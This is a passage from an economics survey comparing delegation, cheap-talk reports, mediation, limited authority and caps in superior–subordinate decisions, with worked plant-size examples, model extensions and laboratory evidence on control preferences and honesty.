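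With b = 0.1, one optimal mediator randomly ignores the subordinate's report about 0.8% of the time and recommends a plant of 0.1. The rest of the time, the mediator recommends 0.1 if x is below 0.04, 0.18 if x is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if x is higher.

The noise makes it possible to use three ranges instead of two. Without it, the superior would infer from a recommendation for the lowest range that x was below 0.04, and she would build 0.02. The subordinate would never report such a small market, because he would always prefer the 0.18 plant. With the noise, she has to allow for the chance that the market is much larger, so her best response to the lowest recommendation is to build 0.1, which is big enough that he is willing to tell the truth.

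The principal's loss with the best neutral mediator is b(1 − b)/3, where b is the agent's bias. With b = 0.1 this is 0.0300, barely less than the 0.0308 she loses with an ordinary report. When b is at most 1/8, two rounds of conversation can do as well as the mediator.

Mediation beats full delegation only if b(1 − b)/3 is less than b², which requires b to be above 1/4. With b = 0.3, a mediator reduces the superior's loss to 0.070, even though she would learn nothing from a direct report. But a cap would reduce it to 0.054, and Goltsman and colleagues show that no mediator can beat the best cap. Mediation is therefore mainly useful to a superior who can't commit to accepting the subordinate's decisions.

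A neutral mediator who follows such a precise random rule may be hard to find. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, shows that whatever the subordinate's bias, some mediator with their own interests can serve the superior just as well. Liang explains that this mediator can be biased in the opposite direction from the subordinate, and mix or conceal messages out of self-interest.

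Liang uses this to find an exception to Dessein's ranking of delegation above communication. Suppose the junior's bias is 1/3, the senior's is −1/9 and the minister can't deal with the junior directly. If the minister delegates, the senior, who prefers smaller plants, will let the junior choose sizes only up to 0.44. The minister's loss is then 0.082, hardly better than deciding with no information. If the senior only passes on information, the loss can fall to 0.074. If the minister could reach the junior directly and cap his choice at 2/3, the loss would be 0.062. Delegation does worse than communication here because the senior sets a lower cap than the minister would.

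### Ruling out one's own options

Besides restricting the subordinate or handing him the decision, the superior can restrict her own choices. She rules out some sizes in advance, asks for a recommendation, and then chooses whichever of the remaining sizes she likes best. Kolotilin and colleagues call this *limited authority*.

With b = 0.1, the superior should keep only 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If x is between 0.1 and 0.3, the subordinate recommends 0.3. She would then like to build 0.2, but she has ruled that out. Since 0.1 and 0.3 are equally good for her, she may as well follow his advice. He knows that she can no longer make small corrections, so he can report five ranges instead of two. Her loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0113, which is close to the 0.0100 of full delegation even though she keeps the final decision.

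When the bias b is small, her loss under limited authority is about (4/3)b², a third more than under full delegation. Limited authority is better than full delegation when the bias is above about 0.197. With b = 0.3, she should keep two sizes, 0.34 and 0.66, and her loss is 0.058.

Keeping more sizes isn't always better. If two of them are close together, she will be tempted to replace the one he recommends with the smaller one. She can prevent this by moving them further apart, but some may then be so extreme that he hardly ever recommends them.

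Kolotilin and colleagues use the theory to explain university tenure. A university could respond to a department's recommendation in many ways, such as raising the candidate's pay without granting tenure or delaying the decision. If it commits to either granting tenure or dismissing the candidate, the department has less reason to exaggerate. The university would also need to resist making exceptions, which may be difficult when a good candidate falls just short.

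### Changing the bias

In all these arrangements, the subordinate's bias is fixed. In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026), the superior can pay to change it, for instance through training, screening or internal controls. She can also pay to give the subordinate better evidence about the decision before he chooses between two options.

Suppose a manager has to decide whether to replace an old production line. He would replace it only if the chance of a breakdown is at least 60%, but the chief executive wants it replaced if the chance is at least 40%. If the evidence puts the chance at 30% or 70%, they agree and the chief executive has no reason to intervene. If it puts the chance at 50%, she should either leave him alone or change his attitude just enough for him to act at 50%. Any further change would take more resources without affecting the decision.

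Gathering evidence and managing the agent's bias can substitute for each other. If the principal can easily change the agent's attitude, she can correct his choices without obtaining decisive evidence. The two can also reinforce each other, since learning that the chance is 50% is useful to her only if she can get him to act on it. Ozbek finds that she does at least as well by seeing the evidence before she intervenes as by intervening first. A company can follow that order more easily with an internal control than with training or culture, which it can't adjust for each decision.

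This all-or-nothing pattern depends on having only two options. When the plant can be any size along a scale, any reduction in b helps the superior. Under full delegation, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.093 would help her as much as imposing the best cap, before counting the cost of the change.

### Comparing the arrangements

The losses below are for the uniform example and exclude setup costs. Those in the report and mediator rows are for the most informative equilibrium, and those in the veto row are for the equilibria described above.

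| Arrangement | What the superior must commit to | Loss, b = 0.1 | Loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Nothing | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Direct report | Nothing | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Best neutral mediator | Hearing the subordinate only through the mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0700 |
| Intermediary with half the bias | Accepting the intermediary's decision, and not letting the intermediary pass it on | 0.0184 | 0.0658 |
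| Veto with a default of 0.5 | Building the default after any rejection | 0.0153 | 0.0687 |
| Limited authority | Never building a size she has ruled out | 0.0113 | 0.0577 |
| Full delegation | Accepting any size | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Best cap | Accepting any size up to 1 − b, and none above it | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |
| Veto with a default of 1 − b | Building the default after any rejection | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

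## When asking for a report is better

Dessein's case for delegation assumes a single decision on a scale, a superior who knows only the range in which the best point lies, and a subordinate who already knows that point and interprets his information correctly. Later models change these assumptions one at a time, and in several of them asking for a report works at least as well as delegating.

### Yes-or-no decisions

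When the question is whether to build a particular plant at all, the chief executive can only follow the manager's answer or reverse it, as with the choice between two standard plants. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies decisions of this kind.

Suppose a proposed plant is equally likely to be good, earning the company $10 million, or bad, losing it $15 million. Knowing only this, the chief executive would turn it down. The manager has studied the site, and his estimate of the chance that the plant is good is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. He cares about the company's profit, but running a good plant would also bring him a private benefit worth $5 million. He therefore wants to build if the chance is at least 50%, while the chief executive would want to build only if it is at least 60%.

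If she delegates, he builds whenever his estimate is above 50%. If she asks for a recommendation instead, he recommends building in the same cases, and she does as he says. When he is in favour, the chance that the plant is good averages 75%, so she can expect to gain $3.75 million by building. When he is against, it averages 25%, so she would expect to lose money by building. The company therefore earns about $1.9 million on average whether she delegates or asks. It would earn $2 million if she could turn down the plants whose chance of being good is between 50% and 60%, but he doesn't tell her which these are.

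She has to put up with some of his bias here, but his recommendation, unlike a report about size, contains everything he would have used to make the decision himself.

Asking for a report becomes better than delegating when the manager's private benefit exceeds $50 million. He then recommends so many bad plants that she does better to ignore him and build nothing. If she delegated to a manager with a benefit of $90 million, for instance, he would build whenever the chance was above 13%, and the company would lose about $0.8 million on average. He would be better off if he could commit to acting as though his benefit were only $50 million, because she would then build some of the plants he recommends. In this model, a report is never worse than delegation, provided the two settle on the informative equilibrium.

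### A superior with evidence of her own

The chief executive may also have commissioned her own study. Suppose it is as good as the manager's but independent of it, and she cannot give it to him. In equilibrium, she rejects the plant if the chance that it is good, based on her study alone, is below 42%, and builds it if that chance is above 87%. In between, she follows the manager's recommendation.

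| How the chief executive decides | Company's average gain |
|---|---|
| She uses only her own study | $2.0 million |
| She delegates whatever her study shows | $1.9 million |
| She combines her study with his recommendation | $2.6 million |

The manager is now more willing to recommend a plant, and does so if his own evidence puts the chance above 35%. His advice matters only when her study falls between 42% and 87%, and studies in that range are favourable on average.

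She could also earn $2.6 million by delegating only when her study falls in that range. The manager would infer from being given the decision that her evidence was inconclusive but fairly favourable, and he would make the choice he would otherwise have recommended. Garfagnini and colleagues find that a report becomes strictly better than delegating once he can say more than yes or no. For example, a strong endorsement can persuade her to build when her own study is discouraging, while a mild one would not be enough. They also find that a report is better than requiring both parties to vote in favour.

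Xu (2024) shows in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* that delegation does not always become more attractive as the subordinate learns more. The superior in Xu's model sees an algorithm's prediction and either acts on it or lets a better-informed human decide. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The service automatically takes up cases with very high scores and leaves the others to a social worker.

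Suppose the service's loss is 3 from a wasted investigation and 7 from failing to investigate a real case. The service should then investigate if the chance of maltreatment is at least 30%. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and opens one only if the chance is at least 50%. In one case, the algorithm estimates the chance at 60%.

| What the social worker knows | Chance after using it | What he does | Service's expected loss if he decides |
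|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than the algorithm | 60% | Investigates | 1.20 |
| A little more | 70% or 40% | Investigates at 70%, drops the case at 40% | 1.53 |
| Much more | 90% or 10% | Investigates at 90%, drops the case at 10% | 0.45 |

A little knowledge makes delegation worse because it sometimes leads the decision-maker to drop a case the service would want to investigate. If he knows much more, he drops only cases the service would drop too. Xu proves that delegation is strictly valuable only if the human's information could lead him to either choice and the superior would agree with whichever he made.

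If the superior can keep the decision, a better-informed subordinate never makes her worse off, since she can act on the prediction alone and lose 1.20. Xu doesn't consider asking the social worker for a recommendation, but in this example that would also protect the superior. She would overrule advice to drop a case with a 40% chance and follow advice to drop one with a 10% chance. Rules that always leave the final decision to a human remove this protection, and Xu finds that they can make some decisions worse than they would be with no human involved.

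### Information the subordinate still has to gather

Dessein's subordinate knows x perfectly without any effort. In *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011) instead let him run trials, such as test sales in which a customer either buys or doesn't. Each trial takes some effort and succeeds with probability x. The scale, the losses and the bias are the same as before.

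After k successes in n trials, the best estimate of x is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With three trials, the possible estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A subordinate with an estimate of 0.4 and a bias of 0.1 would like the superior to choose 0.5. The next estimate he could claim is 0.6, which is just as far from 0.5 as the truth is, so he has no reason to lie. In general, he will report his estimate honestly if his bias is at most half the gap between estimates:

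b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2))

Unlike a perfectly informed subordinate, one who has run only a few trials can't exaggerate by just a little.

The average squared error of an honest estimate is 1/(6(n + 2)), or 0.0333 with three trials. If the bias b is 0.1, the superior loses this much with a report. She loses another 0.0100 if she delegates, because the subordinate adds his bias to the same estimate. But with a perfectly informed subordinate, she lost 0.0308 with a report and only 0.0100 under delegation.

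The arrangement also affects how many trials he runs. Suppose each trial costs the person running it 0.007, in the same units as the loss. At that cost, whoever will make the decision runs three trials. The losses below assume the communication equilibrium that is best for the subordinate, and the last column includes the cost of the superior's own trials.

| Bias, b | Report | Delegation | Superior runs the trials and decides |
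|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0333 | 0.0358 | 0.0543 |
| 0.14 | 0.0556 | 0.0529 | 0.0543 |
| 0.22 | 0.0833 | 0.0817 | 0.0543 |

With a bias of 0.05, the subordinate runs three trials and reports them honestly, so the superior gets the same evidence as she would under delegation, and his bias doesn't affect the decision. With a bias of 0.14, he can honestly report the result of only one trial, so he runs only one, and delegation is slightly better. With a bias of 0.22, he runs none if he has to report, because he couldn't credibly tell her enough to make the effort worthwhile. In that case, she should do the work herself.

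Argenziano and colleagues find that, for every trial cost they consider, reports are best when the bias is low, delegation is best only in a fairly narrow middle range, and deciding alone is best when the bias is high. The middle range disappears as trials become more expensive.

If the superior can see how many trials the subordinate has run, she can do even better by threatening to ignore his report unless he runs more. The threat is credible because there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which his report is uninformative and she ignores it. With a bias of 0.05, he would rather run eight trials and report them honestly than be ignored. Her loss then falls to 0.0167, half of what it would be if she ran the trials herself and stopped at three, as she would choose to. With a bias of 0.14, she can make him run five trials, which reduces her loss to 0.0425 and again makes asking for a report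 better than delegating.

These results come from calculations over a grid of biases and costs, not from a general theorem. When the superior can't see how many trials the subordinate has run, asking for a report does less well, though it is still often better than delegating. The calculations for that case allow at most ten trials.

### Choosing what to learn

A subordinate may also have to decide which questions to study. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2018) consider a superior and a subordinate who agree on the best action given what they know now. New information will make each want to change that action, but by different amounts. The best change is ω for the superior and η for the subordinate, where ω and η each have mean zero and variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. The subordinate can study either as closely as he likes at no cost, and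 the superior can see what he has studied but not what he has found.

If she delegates, he learns η exactly and acts on it. Her average loss is:

Loss with delegation = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

If he has to report, studying only η would make her discount his advice. He can avoid this by learning ω exactly and η only roughly. With the right degree of roughness, the change he favours after weighing everything he knows is also the one she favours. He then has no reason to exaggerate, she follows his advice, and her loss is:

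Loss with a report = (1 − ρ)σ²

A report therefore halves her loss at any correlation between 0 and 1. If σ is $10 million and ρ is 0.8, her average squared miss is 40 under delegation and 20 with a report. The miss with a report would be about 47 if he had studied only η. When Deimen and Szalay hold his information fixed in this way, delegation is better whenever ρ is above 2/3, much as in Dessein's model. At high correlations, a report is better only because it changes what he studies.

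It is less clear that he would choose to study what suits her. Deimen and Szalay's main case uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal distribution. In this case he is indifferent, because he gains exactly as much from learning more about η as he loses from her discounting his advice. They assume he then chooses what is best for her. With still fatter tails, where extreme disagreement is more likely, he strictly prefers to remove the conflict. But with a uniform distribution, he studies only η and accepts the discount, because he can still convey at least 75% of his information. Their result therefore doesn't extend to the uniform distribution used for the pump company.

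The advantage of asking for a report also depends on the superior seeing what the subordinate studies. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant whose requests for files the firm can easily monitor. If the consultant could study in secret, he would have no reason to take the superior's interests into account, and reports would work badly.

The threat of having to report can influence the subordinate even if he never does. Suppose the superior chooses between delegating and asking for a report only after seeing what he has studied. If ρ is below 2/3, he learns just enough about what she wants for her to let him decide. If ρ is above 2/3, she delegates no matter what he studies, so he pays no attention to her interests.

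### When gathering information makes no difference

*Optimally Biased Expertise* also has an expert who must work to become informed, but in its model a report can do exactly as well as delegation. The expert and the superior both want the right decision but start with different beliefs about what it is. Only the expert bears the effort of finding out.

Suppose a president must choose between policies L and R and thinks there is an 80% chance that R is right. If learning is costly enough, an expert who shares this belief will choose R without investigating. The president does better with a less certain expert, ideally one whose odds are the square root of hers. She thinks R is four times as likely to be right as L, so the best expert thinks it is twice as likely. At the lowest cost that stops the like-minded expert from investigating, this less certain expert still investigates, and she expects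 him to choose correctly 85% of the time.

If she asks for his recommendation instead, she has no reason to overrule him. When he recommends L, she puts the chance that L is right at 67%, so she follows his advice even though she initially favoured R. He expects this, so he investigates exactly as he would if the decision were his.

The equivalence holds only if each policy is simply right or wrong and the superior can't see how the subordinate investigated. If she could, she could reward or punish him for it, as the superior does in Argenziano and colleagues' model. The need to gather information is therefore not enough to make a report better. In the cases where a report is better for this reason, the decision is a matter of degree and, usually, the superior can observe the subordinate's work.

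### Decisions that must fit together

In Dessein's model, the superior has one decision to make, and the subordinate knows everything relevant to it. In a company with several divisions, each manager may know only their own market, and the divisions may do better if their decisions match. A company that sells in two countries can save money by using one product design in both, but customers in each country would prefer a design made for them.

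When divisions' decisions need to match, it seems natural for headquarters to make them. Alfred Chandler thought coordination required a managerial hierarchy, but Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, had his divisions coordinate by talking to each other. In 1923 he set up a committee where their engineers could exchange ideas, but it had no authority over the divisions.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models both approaches in a firm with two divisions. Each division loses the squared distance between its decision and its local conditions, plus a weight times the squared distance between the two decisions. A larger weight means a greater need for coordination. Each manager puts weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. The managers either report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or talk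 to each other and then each make their own.

A manager tends to exaggerate his local conditions both to headquarters and to the other division's manager. When the need for coordination is greater, headquarters compromises more between the divisions, so he exaggerates more to move the compromise in his favor. He has less reason to exaggerate to the other manager, who becomes more willing to adjust to what he hears. The table shows how much of the original uncertainty about local conditions remains after they communicate, if λ is 0.75.

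| Weight on coordination | After a report to headquarters | After talk between divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.3% |

Managers always reveal more in reports to headquarters than in reports to each other, because a manager's aims are closer to those of the whole company than to those of the other division. But the difference almost disappears when coordination is very important. Letting the divisions decide also has the advantage that each manager knows his own conditions exactly.

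Alonso and colleagues find that local control is better, however great the need for coordination, if λ is above 1/2 but no more than 17/28, which means that a manager cares about his own division at most about one and a half times as much as about the other. If managers are more selfish than that, local control is still better when the need for coordination is small, but headquarters should decide when the need is large enough. For example, when coordination has a weight of 1, local control is better if λ is 0.6, and headquarters is better if λ is 0.75.

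However, local control may be only slightly better. With a weight of 10 and λ at 0.6, losses under the two arrangements differ by less than 0.02%. As coordination becomes all-important, both lead to the same compromise based on equally good information. A company in that position has little to gain from reorganizing for this reason alone.

### Trading control for information

A superior with two linked decisions can also keep one and delegate the other. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, finds that this can improve the report she gets about the decision she keeps. The effect depends on whether more of one activity raises the return to the other (the two are *complements*) or lowers it (they are *substitutes*).

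A larger plant and a larger sales force are complements. If the chief executive lets the manager choose the sales force, she expects him to make it larger than she would, so she wants a larger plant too. That is closer to the plant he wants, so he has less reason to exaggerate in his report. Two plants that serve the same customers are substitutes. If he controls one and makes it too large, she wants the other to be smaller, so he exaggerates more.

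Suppose the manager wants each activity to respond 20% more strongly to the market than she does. If she controls both activities, he wants her to believe that the market is 20% larger than it is. If he controls one and she controls the other, the exaggeration he wants falls to 12.5% when the activities are complements and each extra unit of one raises the best level of the other by half a unit. It rises to 38% when they are substitutes and each extra unit of one lowers the best level of the other by 0.4 units.

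Better information may not make up for what a boss loses by giving up control of one activity. Alonso finds that sharing complementary activities can be best if the conflict is mild and the subordinate tends to overstate the market, but never if he tends to understate it. If the activities are substitutes, the same person should always control both.

### A subordinate who misjudges his evidence

So far, we have assumed that the subordinate knows how much to trust his information. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks whether an organization should prefer an employee who misjudges this. Espitia calls an employee overconfident if he has too much faith in his evidence and underconfident if he has too little.

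Suppose the best plant costs either $40 million or $80 million, with equal probability, and the manager's private survey identifies the right one 75% of the time. The company's best choice is then a $50 million plant after a low result and a $70 million plant after a high one. The manager would like to spend $8 million more on average, but he also dislikes departing from the usual $60 million and wants to move only half as far from it as the company does.

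If he judges the survey correctly, he builds a $63 million plant after a low result and a $73 million plant after a high one. These are $13 million and $3 million too much, and the average squared excess is 89. If he treats the survey as certain to be right, he builds a $58 million plant after a low result and a $78 million plant after a high one. His overconfidence makes up for his reluctance to change, so the excess is $8 million either way and the average squared excess falls to 64.

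If the manager instead reacted too strongly, wanting to move twice as far from $60 million as the company does, the company would prefer him to make the opposite error and trust the survey too little. Neither error can remove the average excess of $8 million, but the right one makes the excess the same whatever the survey shows. Espitia finds that a correctly calibrated employee is best only when the expected disagreement is the same whatever the evidence shows.

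The organization can make the decision itself if the best employee would be one with very little confidence in his own information. The point of delegating is to use that information, and he would hardly use it. Espitia compares delegation with deciding without the employee's information, not with asking him for a report, so the model doesn't show how misjudgment would affect Dessein's ranking.

### How each premise changes the ranking

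| Dessein's premise | Replacement | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The decision lies on a scale | It is yes or no (Garfagnini and colleagues) | Same outcome if the report is informative; otherwise a report is better |
| The superior knows only the range | She has her own evidence about a yes-or-no decision (Garfagnini and colleagues) | A report is better if it can say more than yes or no |
| The superior knows only the range | She can act on a prediction or delegate (Xu) | Delegating to a better-informed subordinate can be worse than delegating to a less informed one |
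| The subordinate already knows x | He runs costly trials (Argenziano and colleagues) | A report at low bias, delegation in a narrow middle range, deciding alone at high bias |
| The subordinate already knows x | He openly chooses what to study (Deimen and Szalay) | A report is better if extreme disagreement is likely enough |
| The subordinate already knows x | He works to learn which option is right (*Optimally Biased Expertise*) | A report can match delegation |
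| There is one decision | Two divisions' decisions must fit together (Alonso and colleagues) | Headquarters is better only if managers are biased enough and coordination is important enough |
| There is one decision | Two activities affect each other's returns (Alonso) | Sharing control can be best for complements but never for substitutes |
| The subordinate reads his information correctly | He is over- or underconfident (Espitia) | The right error improves delegation; no comparison with a report |

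## Evidence from laboratory experiments and organizations

Laboratory experimenters can control what participants know, pay them according to a model's payoffs, and observe their choices. The participants are often students playing for modest sums, so they may behave differently from managers with careers at stake. Field studies involve real decisions, but researchers can rarely tell what each person knew when a decision came up.

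### Authority and effort in a card game

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game for 504 participants, most of them students in Zurich. A superior and a subordinate see 36 cards. One is face up and worth 10 points to each player. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is the superior's favourite, one is the subordinate's, and the rest are worth nothing. A player's own favourite is worth 40 points to them, and the other player's favourite is worth 20 or 35, depending on the version of the game.

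The superior first decides whether to keep the right to pick a card or give it irrevocably to the other player. Each player then chooses an effort level from 0 to 100. An effort of e gives the player an e percent chance of seeing what is on all the cards and costs 25 × (e/100)² points. The player without the right to pick recommends a card, and the other player makes the choice. In the main versions, participants play ten rounds and are randomly paired again each round.

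The players treated recommendations almost exactly as the theory predicts. Those with the right to pick chose their own favourite at least 97% of the time if they had seen the cards, and followed the recommendation about 95% of the time if they hadn't. Subordinates who hadn't seen the other cards nearly always recommended the face-up card instead of guessing.

The superiors' willingness to delegate was much further from the prediction. In the table, α and β measure congruence by how much each player gains beyond the face-up card's 10 points.

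| α | β | Better choice in theory | Share of rounds delegated | Superior's average profit when she kept the decision | Superior's average profit when she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | Keep | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | Keep | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | Delegate | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | Delegate | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Superiors rarely delegated when congruence was low, as the theory recommends. When it was high, they still kept the decision more often than not, although those who delegated earned 30% to 45% more. Pessimism about the subordinates doesn't explain this reluctance to delegate. Fehr and colleagues asked superiors how hard they expected the subordinate to work in each case. Given these expectations, 68% of the decisions to keep control were mistakes when α and β were both high, and 92% were when only α was high.

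The model's prediction about initiative was more accurate. Nearly all subordinates chose an effort level for each case before learning who would decide, so the figures below compare the same people with and without authority. This avoids a problem with data from firms, where managers may delegate only to employees who respond well.

| α | β | Effort if the superior decides: predicted | Actual | Effort if the subordinate decides: predicted | Actual |
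|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 25 | 23 | 45 | 68 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 25 | 14 | 55 | 68 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 35 | 27 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 35 | 17 | 55 | 65 |

Delegation raised the subordinate's effort in every version of the experiment, by about two to three times as much as predicted. People with authority worked harder than was profitable for them. Subordinates without authority chose zero effort in 29% to 50% of cases, depending on the version, although raising effort from 0 to 5 would have cost only 0.06 points.

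However, the effect seems to come less from fear of interference than the model assumes. In theory, a subordinate who expects his superior to put in ten points more effort should reduce his own by six, but the subordinates reduced theirs by only 1.6. They may have reported their expectations imprecisely, which would make the response look weaker than it was. If the figure is roughly right, a superior who keeps the decision and makes herself too busy to interfere will encourage much less initiative than one who delegates it.

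### Holding on to decisions

Superiors still delegated too little after practice. When Fehr and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, superiors delegated only 57% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

One reason is that superiors disliked seeing a subordinate overrule them. When a superior delegates and the subordinate picks his own favourite, she gets the same number of points whether or not she has seen the cards. Yet superiors who had seen them were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who hadn't. Asked to rate the two situations on a seven-point scale, superiors gave an average of 4.6 to having seen the cards and 6.0 to not having seen them.

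In another version, the player without authority could neither search nor recommend, so nobody could overrule a superior who had delegated. Superiors delegated in 67% of rounds in this version, compared with 41% in a similar version where they could be overruled after delegating, even though delegating paid better there.

Fehr and colleagues suggest that superiors were trying to avoid regret. A superior who delegates and then sees her best card knows that she could have picked it. Regret could also explain why subordinates gave up, since someone who doesn't look at the cards never finds out what he missed. In line with this, superiors who turned down more small gambles in a separate task, which may be a sign of regret aversion, also delegated less.

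Other experimenters have tried to measure how much people value a decision right apart from what they can earn with it. Dessein and Holden describe work by Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), who designed their experiment to rule out regret as an explanation. The experiment uses a gamble's *certainty equivalent*, which is the sure amount that a person considers just as good as the gamble. Suppose a superior is indifferent between delegating, which gives her a gamble she values at $117, and deciding herself, which gives her a gamble she values at $100. The right to decide must then be worth $17 to her.

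Bartling and colleagues found that participants valued control, on average, at 17% of the money at stake, and that this amount rose in proportion to the stakes. Participants who valued control highly in one version of the experiment tended to do so in others. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found that the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to control their own payoff.

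These results support Dessein and Holden's assumption that a superior gets a private benefit, r, from making a decision, but this benefit may have little to do with power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) separates three motives in experiments in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), by contrast, found that people would give up money for power over someone else's payoff. The motive does not affect the calculation of when a superior hoards decisions, but it might affect which decisions she hoards. For example, a superior who wants to rely on herself has no obvious reason to keep decisions that affect only other people.

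In *Delegation and motivation*, Angst and Borowiecki (2013) ran a different game with 130 participants and found that subordinates didn't favour delegation and saw the decision as rather a burden. Subordinates who got to choose also didn't work measurably harder. This conflicts with the large increase in effort in the card game, so the effect may depend on the task. The study also casts some doubt on the idea that a superior can make a job more attractive by leaving more decisions to the employee.

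### Asking or delegating in the laboratory

The card game tests how delegation affects effort. Experiments on Dessein's comparison instead start with a subordinate who already knows the answer.

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had superiors choose between delegating a decision fully and keeping it after hearing a report from the subordinate (cheap talk). They used two games. In one, a superior does better by keeping the decision, whether the subordinate tells the truth or says nothing useful. Superiors almost always kept it, and subordinates told the truth. In the other game, delegation should be better, and superiors chose it more often than communication, though many still kept the decision. Lai and Lim suggest that these superiors expected some subordinates not to think through how to mislead them. A superior who expects this may reasonably ask for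 a report even where delegation is better under the standard theory.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, also let superiors limit the subordinate's options. Their experiment had 466 participants in Amsterdam and used three projects, A, B and C. In three equally likely situations, both parties prefer the same project. In a fourth, they disagree because the superior earns 120 from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the subordinate earns 10, 80 and 120. Only the subordinate knows which situation they are in.

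The superior should therefore allow fewer options when conflict is more likely. The table gives her expected payoff if the subordinate always chooses what is best for himself, and the average number of options that superiors allowed when they had to delegate.

| Chance of conflict | Payoff if she allows A, B and C | Payoff if she allows A and B | Payoff if she allows only A | Options allowed on average |
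|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 1.7 |

Superiors tightened the limits as conflict became more likely, which supports the theory of delegation sets. But they were too lenient when the chance of conflict was 60%, since only 42% of them left the subordinate with a single option. The limits caused little resentment. If a superior ruled out C when C was best for both, the subordinate could punish her by choosing A, which gave them both nothing, instead of B, which gave them both 10. Subordinates did this in only 3% to 10% of cases.

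When superiors could choose between delegating and asking for a message, they asked for a message 63% to 71% of the time. When they could delegate only without restrictions, they asked for one even more often, 85% of the time with a 40% chance of conflict and 94% with a 60% chance. Unlike in the card game, this preference for control didn't clearly hurt them. When the experimenters imposed the arrangement, superiors earned significantly more with messages than with delegation at a 40% chance of conflict, and their earnings didn't differ significantly at 25% or 60%.

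These results don't contradict Dessein, because the theory gives no clear ranking of delegation and reporting for this game. The subordinate in Dessein's model always wants a larger plant than the superior does, whereas the subordinate in this game has a reason to hide information only when the two parties disagree. With a 40% chance of conflict, a superior can expect 70 from the best restricted delegation and between 70 and about 75 from a report, depending on which equilibrium the parties reach.

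### When subordinates reveal more than theory predicts

Superiors may also prefer reports because people are more honest than the theory assumes. According to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, experiments on cheap talk, including one by Cai and Wang (2006), typically find messages far more informative than predicted. Beyond cheap talk, a meta-analysis by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) of 90 experiments on how people report private information found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

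This weakens the case for delegation because honesty improves a report but doesn't limit a subordinate who makes the decision himself. A manager can build a plant that is $8 million too big without lying. In Dessein's terms, a dislike of lying reduces the loss of information but not the loss of control.

The plant example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the subordinate's loss is the squared distance between the plant and his ideal, plus c times the square of his exaggeration, where c measures how much he dislikes lying. If the superior subtracts k from whatever figure he reports, he does best to exaggerate by:

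(k + b)/(1 + c)

She is right to subtract k only if he exaggerates by exactly that amount. Setting the expression equal to k gives:

k = b/c

With b = 0.1 and c = 0.5, he adds 0.2 to the truth, or $16 million for the pump company. She subtracts it and builds exactly the right plant, so her loss is zero, compared with 0.0100 under delegation. He doesn't exaggerate further because his discomfort at telling a bigger lie would outweigh the benefit of a bigger plant.

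The calculation assumes that the manager can report figures above the top of the scale. If c were only 0.05, he would have to add 2, or $160 million, to every figure, which he could not do in a serious report. A weak dislike of lying would therefore help the superior less than the formula suggests. Kartik (2009) shows more generally that reports can be more informative, and more attractive relative to delegation, when lying makes the sender worse off.

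It isn't clear, however, that subordinates in experiments are honest because they dislike lying. Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, note that subordinates may not see how lying would help them, and cite Blume, Lai and Lim (2023) for evidence against a bias towards truth-telling. The reason affects whether this honesty would carry over to firms, because a manager who has written investment proposals for twenty years has had time to learn what exaggeration can achieve, but may still dislike lying.

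In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, subordinates were honest mainly when honesty benefited them. They nearly always told the truth when both parties preferred the same project, but when interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2% to 12% of cases. Yet in a separate game that rewarded lying, 34% of the subordinates always told the truth. People who refuse to lie in one setting may therefore lie in another.

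A few trusting superiors may be enough to make messages informative. Suppose project C is best for both parties, but most superiors will choose A whatever they hear. The subordinate can say that B is best and get 10 if that persuades the superior, or tell the truth and get 100 if she takes him literally. Even if the lie always worked, he should tell the truth when more than one superior in ten would take him literally. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think trusting superiors probably contributed to the honesty they observed, along with a smaller number of subordinates who disliked lying.

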